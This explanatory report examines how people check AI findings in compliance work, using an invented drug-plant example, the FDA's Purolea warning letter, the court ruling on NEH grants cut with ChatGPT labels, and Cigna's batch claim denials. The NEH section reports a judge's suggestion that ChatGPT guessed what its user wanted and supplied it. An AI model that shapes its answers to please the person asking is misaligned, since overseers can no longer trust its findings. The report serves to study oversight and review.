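# Human verification of AI findings in regulated compliance review

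## What the AI reports and what a person can check

Compliance review means comparing what an organisation did with what the rules required. In drug manufacturing, insurance, public funding and other regulated fields, organisations now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), often a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained on text to generate text. The AI reads a record, compares it with a procedure or a law and reports whether it found a breach. A person then approves or rejects the report, often after reading only a few lines. The value of the approval depends on what that person looked at first. Drug manufacturing is a good case to study because its rules specify in detail who must check what, and against which documents.

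### Review in a drug plant

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to specification. The United States calls its version current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). The European Commission's *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013), the first chapter of the EU's GMP guide, asks for clearly defined processes, trained staff and records showing that the staff took every required step. The records are needed because a finished tablet reveals little about how it was made. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes in its *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006) that a manufacturer cannot rely on testing alone to ensure quality.

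A drug plant keeps a record for each batch, which is a copy of the approved instructions that staff fill in as they work. The American rules, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR, 1978), require it to include dates, equipment, weights, laboratory results, the yield, and the people who performed and checked each significant step. The company's quality unit is the group that must approve or reject procedures, records and batches. The eCFR's *Production record review* section requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records before a batch leaves the plant. It also requires the company to investigate any unexplained discrepancy, including in other batches that may share the fault. The FDA normally expects the unit to be independent of production. Where one person has to do both jobs, it recommends that somebody outside production periodically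 review that person's quality work.

Much of what the unit reads concerns deviations. A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved procedure or limit, though GMP-Verlag's *What is a deviation?* says there is no universal definition and each company must set its own. American law requires staff to record and justify deviations but does not forbid them outright. For example, the eCFR allows a time limit to be exceeded if the delay does not compromise the product. The reviewer therefore has to decide both whether a departure happened and how much it matters.

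WHO's *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), a guidance note for vaccine makers that is not an official WHO document, sorts deviations into three grades. A minor deviation affects no quality attribute, critical process parameter or critical piece of equipment. A major deviation does, but harm to patients is unlikely. Harm is highly probable with a critical deviation. Major and critical deviations call for an investigation of the root cause, while the plant may close a minor one with an immediate correction. A minor deviation that keeps recurring can become a major one.

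After the investigation, the plant repairs the immediate problem, removes its cause and tries to prevent similar problems. These steps are called corrective and preventive action (CAPA). The European Commission warns that investigators who blame human error must justify that conclusion and take care that they have not overlooked a fault in the process or procedure.

A named person has to approve the work at several points. ECA's *The true Effort behind a GMP Deviation*, from an organisation that runs GMP training, explains that under the EU guide a competent person should approve a deviation in writing. A Qualified Person must also certify every batch before it goes on sale in the EU. An older version of the EU text, the European Commission's *Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release*, gave as a reason that investigators need to find the certifying person and the relevant records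 quickly when a defect or a recall occurs. The version in force since 2016 lets the Qualified Person rely on the company's quality systems instead of redoing everyone's work, provided the person has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", as quoted in ECA's *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*. The same condition is sensible for relying on an AI.

### From the record to the summary

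In an invented example, a plant makes cough syrup, and its procedure allows the mixed syrup to stand for at most 24 hours before filling starts. An operator has written in the batch record that mixing ended at 14:10 on Monday and filling began at 16:40 on Tuesday, so the syrup stood for 26 hours and 30 minutes. The operator also noted that a mechanic replaced a pump seal. An AI reads the record and reports to the reviewer: "Hold time exceeded by 2 h 30 min owing to pump repair. Minor deviation. No effect on quality expected."

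Behind those three sentences lies a chain of seven links, any of which can fail.

| Link | In the syrup example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | The operator's entries | The operator wrote a time from memory, or somebody changed it later |
| Extracted data | 14:10 Monday, 16:40 Tuesday | The AI misreads a digit or skips a page |
| Rule | At most 24 hours | The AI applies an outdated version, or another product's limit |
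| Reasoning | 26 h 30 min exceeds 24 h; the repair caused the delay | The AI counts from the wrong step, or takes a nearby event for the cause |
| Finding | The batch broke the limit | The AI reports one breach and overlooks another |
| Severity | Minor | No data show that the extra time is harmless |
| Summary | Three sentences | The text omits a doubt, a missing test or an earlier occurrence |

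The original record is the first capture of the data, together with the information needed to reconstruct how people made and changed it. In an electronic system, part of that information is in the audit trail, a computer-generated, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted what. If mixing ended at 11:10 and somebody later changed the entry to 14:10, the AI can make no mistakes and still understate the delay by three hours.

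Suppose the record is true, but the AI reads a handwritten 14:10 as 17:10. It subtracts correctly, gets 23 hours and 30 minutes, applies the correct limit and reports, "Hold time 23 h 30 min, within the 24-hour limit. No deviation." A reviewer who reads only that line will find no fault in it, because everything after the misread digit is correct. A later error is easier to see. If the AI had extracted the right times and then written "26 h 30 min, within the 24-hour limit", the sentence would contradict itself. A coherent summary therefore provides evidence about the last few steps but very little evidence about the first ones.

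Tidy reports that do not show their evidence were a problem before AI. The 2016 data on inspection failings from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, include a complaint that deviation reports did not show the evidence for the root cause they proposed.

### Four errors, and who could notice them

A false flag is a report of a breach that did not happen. False flags waste time, but they lead people to check the record. Suppose the plant had raised the syrup's limit to 36 hours and the AI used the old procedure. A reviewer who remembers the change will notice the error. Otherwise, the reviewer will probably send the case on for investigation, where somebody should open the current procedure.

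A missed issue is a real breach that the AI does not report, as with the misread 17:10. The reviewer sees a reassuring line or, in a system that displays only flags, nothing, so reading the output more carefully does not help. Stansfield's *“Human-in-the-Loop” Is Not Enough* describes the same problem in health-care security audits, where an AI rates a control as effective and an analyst signs after a quick look, though the underlying data may be incomplete. The scenario is hypothetical, but it could happen without any unusual failure.

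The AI can also reach the right result for a wrong reason. The syrup did stand too long, but suppose the AI blames a pump repair, while the maintenance log shows that the repair took twenty minutes and that the real cause was a shift without a filling crew. If the reviewer approves the finding, the plant will act on the stated cause and service its pumps, and the next batch will wait just as long. A reader who has only the summary would have no reason to doubt the explanation, though someone who knows the filling line might.

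The remaining error is a wrong severity grade, which can depend on a small detail. In the WHO note's examples, having poorly trained staff is a minor deviation if they clean a warehouse but a major one if they run sterility tests. Air pressure outside its limits is minor in a low-grade washing area and major where staff fill sterile products. A summary that reads "training incomplete, minor" omits the task the staff were doing, which a trained reader would need to know to catch a wrong grade. The note also advises plants without risk data to treat every process parameter as potentially critical, so the "minor" in the syrup example would need a study to support it.

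### Four depths of checking

A reviewer can simply sign. The approval then records a name and a date, and it catches none of these errors.

A reviewer who judges plausibility goes a little further, reading the summary and asking whether it makes sense. Rochia (2026), a former compliance officer in the French public finance administration, argues in *Don't Trust. Verify* that this is what analysts do under time pressure. He grants that it catches obvious errors and conflicts with known facts. It would catch the summary that contradicts itself, but not the misread digit.

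The reviewer checks the evidence by comparing the times, limit, cause and grade the AI reported with the batch record and the current procedure. This exposes the misread digit if the reviewer also opens records the AI passed as clean. But because the AI's summary guides where the reviewer looks, the reviewer can still miss a second breach on a page the summary doesn't mention.

A person can redo the assessment independently by reading the whole record without seeing the AI's answer, reaching a finding and only then comparing the two. They may still miss things, but not because the AI missed them. This takes roughly as much labour as the AI was supposed to save, so it is hard to justify for every record. It also fails if the original record is false and nobody looks at the audit trail.

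American drug law already requires different depths of checking for different kinds of work. For laboratory tests, the eCFR requires a second person's signature to show that the original records "have been reviewed for accuracy, completeness, and compliance", which means checking the evidence itself. For the yield of a batch, one person must do the calculation and another must verify it independently. Automated equipment may do the calculation instead, but one person must still verify it. For computer systems more generally, the amount of input and output checking depends on the system's complexity and reliability. These rules were written for calculations and formulas, not language models, so they should not be expected to settle how closely to check an AI's reading of a deviation.

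Rochia distinguishes review, which judges whether an output is acceptable, from verification, which examines the inputs, assumptions and alternatives behind it. Verifying a compliance finding means testing it against the original record and the rule. Rochia would also have the verifier understand which conclusions the vendor's settings prevented the model from reaching, though he concedes that vendors rarely document such constraints in a usable way. His article is an opinion piece without data, and this demand looks too strong for a drug plant, where the batch record and the procedure exist apart from the model. A reviewer can establish that the syrup stood for 26 hours and 30 minutes without knowing anything about how the AI works. But a reviewer can't tell from a single record how often the AI misses breaches across thousands of them, so that rate has to be measured.

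### Why reviewers stop short

Human-in-the-loop is the usual term for a process in which a model provides input and a person makes the decision. The draft EU rules on AI in drug manufacturing, published by the inspectors' body PIC/S, use it in this sense. The term doesn't specify how thoroughly the person must check the model's input, and people are known to tend towards superficial checks.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by ordering new pump seals because the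 AI wrongly reported that the pump was at fault. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for instance by releasing syrup that stood too long.

Skill does not seem to prevent these errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, reports that imperfect decision aids lead to both kinds of error, and that complacency, a related problem, affects experts as well as novices. Rochia suspects that fluent AI text makes the problem worse. That is plausible, but a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no study that had tested it directly.

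A shallow check usually leaves the same record as a deep one. The file shows a reviewer's name and a date whether the reviewer recalculated the hold time or only clicked "approve". This became a pressing issue for manufacturers in April 2026, when the FDA sent the drug maker Purolea a letter about AI-written procedures that nobody had checked. A company that relies on AI findings has to decide how deeply to check each kind of finding, and when, and work out how it could show an outsider that the check took place.

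## Purolea: AI-written procedures that nobody checked

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products it sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, describes their findings and gave the company 15 working days to respond. According to the trade publication BioSpace, the letter appears to be the agency's first warning letter to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing.

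The owner told the investigators that she used AI agents to help the company comply with FDA regulations. An AI agent is a program, usually built on an LLM, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Purolea's agents had written the standards the plant would use to judge its own work: its drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits that a drug or an ingredient must meet, and a master record is the template for each batch record.

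The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product within its specification. For the cough syrup in the earlier example, the plant might make several batches and sample different parts of the tank to show that mixing spreads the active ingredient evenly. The owner replied that she had not known the law required validation, because the AI agent had never told her. FDA redacted part of its description of the agents and published none of the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell whether she ever asked for a list of legal requirements.

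Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the letter went out, but some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates. FDA asked how the company would verify that those products met their specifications.

### What the two rules require

The US regulation 21 CFR 211.22(c), in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. A procedure needs the same approval whether a consultant wrote it, the owner copied it from another plant or an AI generated it. FDA concluded that Purolea had violated this requirement by failing to review the AI's documents for accuracy and compliance.

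The other section, 211.100, requires written procedures for production and process control, designed to assure that a drug has the qualities its maker claims. The relevant departments must draft, review and approve these procedures, and the quality unit must review and approve them. The procedures must include every requirement in the same subpart of the regulations.

FDA cited section 211.100 for the missing process validation, although the word "validation" does not appear there. The explicit wording is in section 211.110, which calls for control procedures that "validate the performance" of processes likely to cause variability. An owner who read only section 211.100 would still have needed to know that FDA interprets it as requiring process validation.

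If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This requirement is broader than 211.22(c) because it also covers recommendations that are not procedures or specifications, such as an answer to "Which tests does this product need?"

### A wrong line and a missing requirement

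Purolea's failure to review its documents is the simpler of its two AI problems. Suppose an AI writes that mixed syrup may stand for 42 hours when the plant's data support only 24. A reviewer would find the error by comparing that line with the data. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes the attorney Kalie Richardson as calling Purolea's AI documents "completely inaccurate". The published letter identifies no specific error in them, so her description goes further than the public record. The violation didn't depend on an error, though, because the company had to review the documents even if every line was right.

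Tracing values to their sources would not catch the missing validation. If the AI's mixing procedure gave the correct speed, time and temperature, each value would pass, and there would be no line about validation to trace. Hubmayr points out in *What You're Not Told by AI*, on the blog of ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, that a clean, professional procedure can omit process validation and give no indication that anything is missing. Closer reading doesn't help with this omission, just as it didn't help with the misread hold time.

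The omission is also harder to catch than that misreading, which could be checked against the true times in the syrup's batch record. At Purolea the gap was in the procedures themselves. The quality unit reviews batch records for compliance with what the eCFR calls the company's "established, approved written procedures". If those procedures never call for validation, a batch made without it can still comply with them. A second AI that compared the batch records with the procedures would correctly report no deviation.

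To find the gap, a reviewer has to work in the other direction, starting from a list of requirements that does not come from the AI and looking for each one in the company's documents. For the syrup plant, part of the list might look like this:

| Requirement in the American rules | Where the plant's documents cover it |
|---|---|
| Test the identity of each component (211.84) | Receiving procedure, step 3 |
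| Set time limits for production phases where appropriate (211.111) | Mixing procedure, step 9 |
| Test each batch for objectionable microorganisms where necessary (211.165) | Release specification, line 6 |
| Validate processes that may cause variability (211.110) | Nothing found |

The last row shows the omission even if every sentence in the plant's documents is true. Part of this exercise is already a legal duty, because 211.100 requires the procedures to include everything in its subpart. That subpart has only eight sections, so comparing them with Purolea's procedures would not have been much work. A complete list would also draw on the other subparts, which cover matters such as cleaning and component testing, and on FDA's guidance.

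The list has to be independent to be useful, because the agent that left validation out of the procedures might also leave it out of the list, and a different AI might have the same gap. *Won’t Get Fooled Again*, a commentary on the case by the law firm AGG, concludes that companies cannot rely on AI agents to identify which requirements apply to them.

An experienced quality manager knows much of the list from memory and would probably have asked for the validation data straight away. Richardson told Eglovitch that nobody at the company knew enough about GMP to see that the AI was wrong. The eCFR requires continuing CGMP training for manufacturing staff and requires consultants to be qualified in the subjects they advise on. FDA told Purolea that it should hire such a consultant to audit the entire operation. A written list still has an advantage over an expert's memory because other people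 can inspect it. The law firm Dechert advises companies to keep records showing that reviewers actively find and resolve gaps in AI-generated content, and a completed list would be such a record.

Richardson also recommended a closed system, in which the company knows what source material the AI uses. She noted that FDA had not addressed the inputs, and guessed that Purolea had used an off-the-shelf product. With a closed system, a reviewer could confirm that the validation rule was among the sources, although the AI could still leave it out of the procedure.

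### An ordinary quality case?

The plant had many problems besides its use of AI. FDA reported insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing space to the outdoors. Purolea released its products without testing them for microorganisms. It relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and it did not adequately test ingredients at high risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed the batch records before release.

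James Boiani, an attorney at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considers the case "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved". Other evidence gives this view some support. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) examined five FDA documents that mention AI and found more severe, better-established violations alongside the AI remark in every one. The sample is small, but the finding is consistent with National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026), which lists inadequate quality units among the recurring problems in FDA's letters to foreign drug makers this year.

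Companies could be ignorant of the rules before they used AI agents. FDA's *Bio-Medical Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Corporation* (2026), a warning letter sent two months before Purolea's, reports that a Houston manufacturer acknowledged lacking an adequate understanding of CGMP. The plant had no classified cleanrooms, although its product was supposed to be sterile.

Boiani's reading is legally convincing. FDA applied rules from 1978 and had ample grounds to act without mentioning AI. He does find the cause unusual, because software had replaced people and their critical thinking. The owner's account supports this for the missing validation, but FDA did not link the insects or the missing laboratory tests to AI. The letter's subject was new for the agency, though. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* points out that earlier AI letters concerned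 whether an AI product was itself a medical device, whereas this one concerned AI as a compliance tool.

The case is a poor guide to what a competent company should do. Purolea had nobody who could check the AI's work, whereas a large manufacturer has qualified reviewers, but the AI may produce far more than they can read.

### How much review FDA expects

In May 2026 Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug centre, applied the letter's demand to the whole industry. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) relays his remarks from the trade publication Inside Health Policy. He repeated the letter's words about any output or recommendation almost exactly, but added that the reviewer must be an expert and that the review must come before anyone acts on the output. HHS, the US health department, has since selected him as permanent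 director. His remarks do not have the force of a regulation, but they make it harder to dismiss the sentence in the letter as advice for one badly run plant.

Neither Davis nor the letter specified how thorough the review must be. The National Law Review article, by Boiani's firm, considers a standard under which a company would review less as it showed its tool to be more reliable, which the firm thinks could encourage innovation. The existing rule on computer systems already scales checking to reliability, which gives some basis for such a standard. The draft EU rules would also allow a trade-off between testing a model and reviewing its output.

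Some similar-sounding FDA statements concern a different stage. Eglovitch's *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reports on a talk by Tina Kiang, who directs regulations and guidance in FDA's pharmaceutical quality office. Kiang told manufacturers to consider the overall risk of a model, the consequence of the decision and the model's influence on it. These factors determine how much assessment a model needs before a company builds it into a process, not how carefully a person must read each result afterwards. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) also concludes that companies must validate AI for its specific purpose. Vernessa Pollard, who leads the firm's FDA practice, told BioSpace that companies also need a human in the loop.

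The opposing argument relies on the words "any output", which make no exception for reliable tools. This argument seems decisive for procedures and specifications, because 211.22(c) already requires approval of every one, however accurate the tool has been in the past. The dispute is over everything else an AI produces, especially the many small findings of no problem.

Checking all of those could take more time than the AI saves. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI makes 1,000 comparisons in each batch record and a person needs one minute to check each against the original. Checking one batch would take nearly 17 hours. A plant that makes 20 batches a month would need about 333 hours of checking a month, or roughly two full-time employees. If the plant allowed only three hours per batch, reviewers would have about 11 seconds for each comparison. They could still clear every output, as FDA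 demands, but would have time to verify hardly any of them.

Quality staff have little reason to propose a lighter review. As the National Law Review article notes, they could be held responsible for violations, and FDA has not made clear what validation would justify reducing review. This uncertainty may already be slowing adoption. BioSpace's *Compliance concerns hinder rollout of AI in drug manufacturing* reports a survey of more than 400 professionals by CRB, which designs and builds drug plants. Only 9% were using AI in most or many of their regulated manufacturing applications, or scaling it up to that level. Almost half named accuracy or quality as a major concern, and the next most common concern was insufficient validation standards. The survey did not measure the burden of human review, so it cannot show how much of the hesitation comes from FDA's demand.

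Lawyers and companies were asking for clearer rules before the letter. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports one such request, made at a December 2025 conference, about AI that is used to make a product but isn't part of it. The drug centre has since added AI to the guidance it plans to issue in 2026, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. Pollard expects guidance on AI in GMP within one to two years. FDA's device centre has gone further with an August 2026 discussion paper, which raises the possibility that clinicians could review a sample of a generative AI device's outputs once it is on the market (Mintz, *FDA In Flux*, 2026). That proposal doesn't apply to drug plants, but it shows that part of the agency is willing to consider sampling.

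The letter requires a person to clear "any output" but doesn't specify how thoroughly, which leaves room for a workable compromise. A company could compare every new procedure with an independent list of requirements and check every flagged deviation against the batch record. It could then clear the "no deviation" results in groups, after reading a sample of the underlying records. It is unknown whether FDA would accept clearing results in groups. Before reducing any checking, the company would also have to measure how often the AI left out requirements, as well as the accuracy of what it wrote. A validation study that measured only accuracy could miss the failure that Purolea's owner described.

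## The humanities grants: decisions taken from 120-character explanations

A lawsuit over humanities funding has made public the exact question US government staff asked an AI about each grant, and many of the answers, whereas FDA published none of Purolea's prompts. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for scholarship, museums and public programmes. In the first days of April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

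Judge McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* traces the selection to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025. Trump had ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH's staff had already rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. To find more grants to cancel, Fox asked ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot built on an LLM, about the grants rated "not applicable".

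He submitted each grant's short description from NEH's spreadsheet to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no.

### One grant, from application to letter

The Whaling Museum & Education Center had won money to explain the history of whaling at its site and to design an exhibit in a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. An application to NEH normally goes through a panel of expert reviewers, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chair decides. Fox and Cavanaugh didn't open any of the application or review material, or consult project websites. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the amount, and whether any money remained unpaid.

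The planned exhibit was "visitor-responsive, inclusive, inquiry-based and impactful", according to its description. In a museum, "inclusive" could mean ramps, labels that children can read, or an account of who crewed the ships. The application might have clarified the meaning, but ChatGPT had only the description.

Fox also gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and did not know how the model would interpret the term. The words "relate at all" set the threshold about as low as possible. "Yes" was not clearly a mistake, because the description contains the word "inclusive" and inclusion is part of DEI. The question did not distinguish a diversity programme from a museum that wants to welcome its visitors, and that breadth is enough to explain the whaling answer. McMahon suggests instead that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests what Fox wanted and supplied it. She cites no test of this,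 and ChatGPT did answer "no" for some grants, including one for veterans in West Texas to discuss books about war.

A drug plant would have the same problem if it asked an AI whether a deviation "relates at all to product quality", since almost every deviation does. The grades in the WHO note are more useful because they specify what to look for, such as an effect on a critical process parameter.

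ChatGPT's reason, as McMahon quotes it, was that the museum sought to "create an inclusive and impactful experience, which is aligned with DEI principles". This repeats two adjectives from the description but leaves out the whales, so somebody who read only the reason would not know that it concerned a whale skeleton. A limit of 120 characters allows about twenty words, which leaves little room for evidence or doubt, and the answer had to be yes or no. Careful writers' short descriptions can be inaccurate too. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's note on the case, calls the exhibit "a study on whaling".

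Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons into the spreadsheets he sent to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, under the heading "DEI Rationale". McDonald did not know that an AI had written them. Grant holders then received a standard letter. One version said that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and had materially failed to comply with its terms, although nobody had made such a finding about any particular recipient. It didn't mention DEI or include ChatGPT's twenty-word reason, so the museum could not have known what to contest. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name on the letters.

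### Evidence that nobody reviewed the answers

McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. She relied on the absence of any disagreement with ChatGPT. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant that Fox had let continue after reading ChatGPT's reason and rejecting it.

The innocent explanation, that ChatGPT was right every time, becomes less plausible as the number of answers grows. If a careful reviewer would reject only one answer in 100, and the answers were independent, the chance of no rejections in 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. The opinion counts 1,057 grants terminated because of a DEI label, though some of those labels may have come from NEH's staff. Some answers were also visibly flawed, since ChatGPT had answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial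 house in Albany and a museum of ornamental metalwork. Fox testified that he identified minority subjects by whether a project was "focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". Metalwork is hard to fit under any of those, so by his own test he should have disagreed at least once.

A better explanation is that disagreeing with a DEI label might not have saved a grant. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so several hundred lost their funding without a DEI label. McDonald testified that the aim was, as far as possible, a "clean slate". If Fox wanted to cancel nearly everything, he had little reason to check an answer that helped him do it. This makes the case a poor example of automation bias, because the missing disagreements may reflect what the reviewers wanted rather than too much trust in a machine. A drug plant manager who needs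 to ship a batch has a similar incentive not to question a finding of "no deviation".

Fox's word-for-word copying is weaker evidence of poor review than the contents of the file. A reviewer who agrees with a reason need not rewrite it, and copying keeps a record of where it came from. But anyone reading for sense had two grounds to question ChatGPT's explanation for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The explanation describes that influence and ends with "#DEI" without connecting the two, and it runs to nearly 180 characters when the prompt allowed 120.

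The two men did not open the applications, so they could not have checked a description against its source. Cavanaugh said he considered the descriptions thorough. The government could fairly argue that a description is enough to sort a grant by topic when the subject is plain from one line, as with a biography of a civil-rights lawyer. But a description is not enough when the decision turns on a word like "inclusive", because the reviewer has to know what the applicant meant by it.

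The speed of the review is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. Fox and Cavanaugh first met NEH's leaders on 12 March, and the first letters are dated 1 April. Cavanaugh admitted to using "pressure tactics" to speed up the work, but an executive order had also required agencies to finish reviewing their grants within 30 days. Two people who did nothing else during the 15 working days between the meeting and the letters would have had about ten minutes for each of 1,400 grants, enough to read a description and open the application in doubtful cases.

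The two men's inexperience is also ambiguous evidence. Neither had administered grants or judged work in the humanities, but the government could argue that they were applying a political criterion, which takes no scholarship. McDonald's testimony is harder to dismiss. When lawyers showed him ChatGPT's reason for labelling a project to digitise old flap books, he said that it "mischaracterizes the grant". He had hindsight and a lawyer's questions to help him, but evidently a person could find some of the errors by comparing the reason with the project's description.

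McDonald had also objected at the time, writing to Fox on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when the stated reason itself showed no DEI component. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected this recommendation. They may have considered it first, but the opinion describes no grant-by-grant reply. McDonald could recognise the errors but had no power to correct them, and he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision".

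When lawyers questioned him, Fox defended some of ChatGPT's answers, including its label for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. His testimony shows that he agreed with those answers by then, but not that he had considered ChatGPT's reasons before the letters went out.

### The government's defence and the ruling

The government's lawyers argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. They said Fox had used it only to bring out the context of the grants and to inform the stated reasons. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames an AI for invented citations in a brief.

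In many good human-in-the-loop processes, the AI's answer is an intermediary step. The government's claim that this was true here failed because it could not show that anyone had later judged the answers. Even proof of that review would not have won the case, because the legal violations did not depend on poor review.

McMahon held that the government violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for the viewpoints they were perceived to express and for their association with the Biden administration. She also held that it violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants for termination, and that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate them. She writes that it did not matter whether a DEI label was correct. The terminations would still have been unconstitutional if experts had read every application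 in full and applied the same criterion.

The plaintiffs also argued that the government had acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants en masse without considering them individually, a claim that bore more directly on the quality of the review. McMahon left it undecided because the Supreme Court had put her jurisdiction over it in doubt and deciding it would not have changed the remedy. Her findings about review therefore answer the attempt to blame ChatGPT, but they don't set a legal standard for how much review is enough.

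The judge ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. It was unclear on the evening of the ruling whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

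The constitutional holdings do not apply to a private drug manufacturer, because those amendments restrain the government. A district court's ruling also doesn't bind other courts, and this court did not apply any of the statutes that define human involvement in automated decisions. Sidley still sees lessons for any organisation that uses generative AI, chiefly that a decision-maker cannot choose a tool and then blame it for the result. For drug makers, this adds little to 211.22(c), the rule FDA applied to Purolea. The findings of fact are more useful to them, as an example of what a judge may examine when an organisation claims that a person was in charge.

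### Why the prompts became evidence

When a US court reviews an agency's decision, it is entitled to see everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon found that they didn't explain how the grants had been selected, and ordered the government to produce more. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheets, which let the court compare each description with ChatGPT's answer. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete.

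The prompt and the answers both mattered, because the prompt contained the test that Fox had applied and DOGE had used the answers as the reasons for its decisions on individual grants. With both on file, a reader can also tell whether a problem lay in the question or in the answer.

Private companies do not compile an administrative record, but in litigation they may have to hand over relevant documents. Sidley advises them to assume from the outset that an opponent could obtain the prompts and outputs from AI-assisted work, including compliance, audit and claims review. The advice covers even outputs that turn out to be wrong or that the company never adopts.

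A cautious company might respond by keeping fewer records, but that could hurt its own defence. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app, and some messages were lost. McMahon refused to penalise the government because the plaintiffs had already won on the surviving evidence and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of the messages. Fox testified that they used the app mainly to coordinate where people were. But if any of the lost messages recorded a real discussion of a grant, the government could no longer use them to show that a review had happened.

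A useful record would have started with a written definition of DEI, fixed before the first prompt. For each "yes" from the AI, it would then have shown what the reviewer opened and concluded, and when. An invented entry for the whaling museum might read: "AI: yes, because 'inclusive'. Application, page 4: the word refers to step-free access. Outside our definition. Continue the grant." One such entry would have supplied the missing example of a reviewer disagreeing with the AI. Dozens, made before the letters went out, would have been good evidence that somebody was reading the applications. Written replies to McDonald's objections would also have helped.

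Entries that agree with the AI can also be evidence of review, if they cite something that the AI's reason does not contain. A reviewer can write "agreed" without opening the application, but would find it difficult to give the right page number. Counting disagreements is less reliable, because reviewers who know that disagreements are counted can overrule a few harmless findings to put some on record.

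For DOGE, such a record would have answered the finding about review, but it would also have documented the constitutional violation in each grant decision, because the criterion itself was unlawful. A plant that checks its syrup against a 24-hour limit does not have that problem. Its reviewer can cite the batch-record page that shows the two times, along with the version of the procedure that sets the limit, and an inspector can look up both.

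## Cigna and Uber: how law tells a review from a signature

The humanities ruling left open how much review is enough. Two disputes that began earlier address that question more directly. Cigna in the United States and Uber in Europe each used software to pick out cases, had employees confirm the results, and then presented them as human decisions. Courts had to decide whether humans had in fact made those decisions.

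### How PxDx turns a code into a denial

Cigna is one of the largest American health insurers. For some routine tests it uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and Cigna keeps a list of which diagnoses it considers to make each procedure medically necessary. If the two codes match the list, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software sends the claim for denial to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

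In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to former employees, Cigna's medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Internal documents showed that the medical directors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

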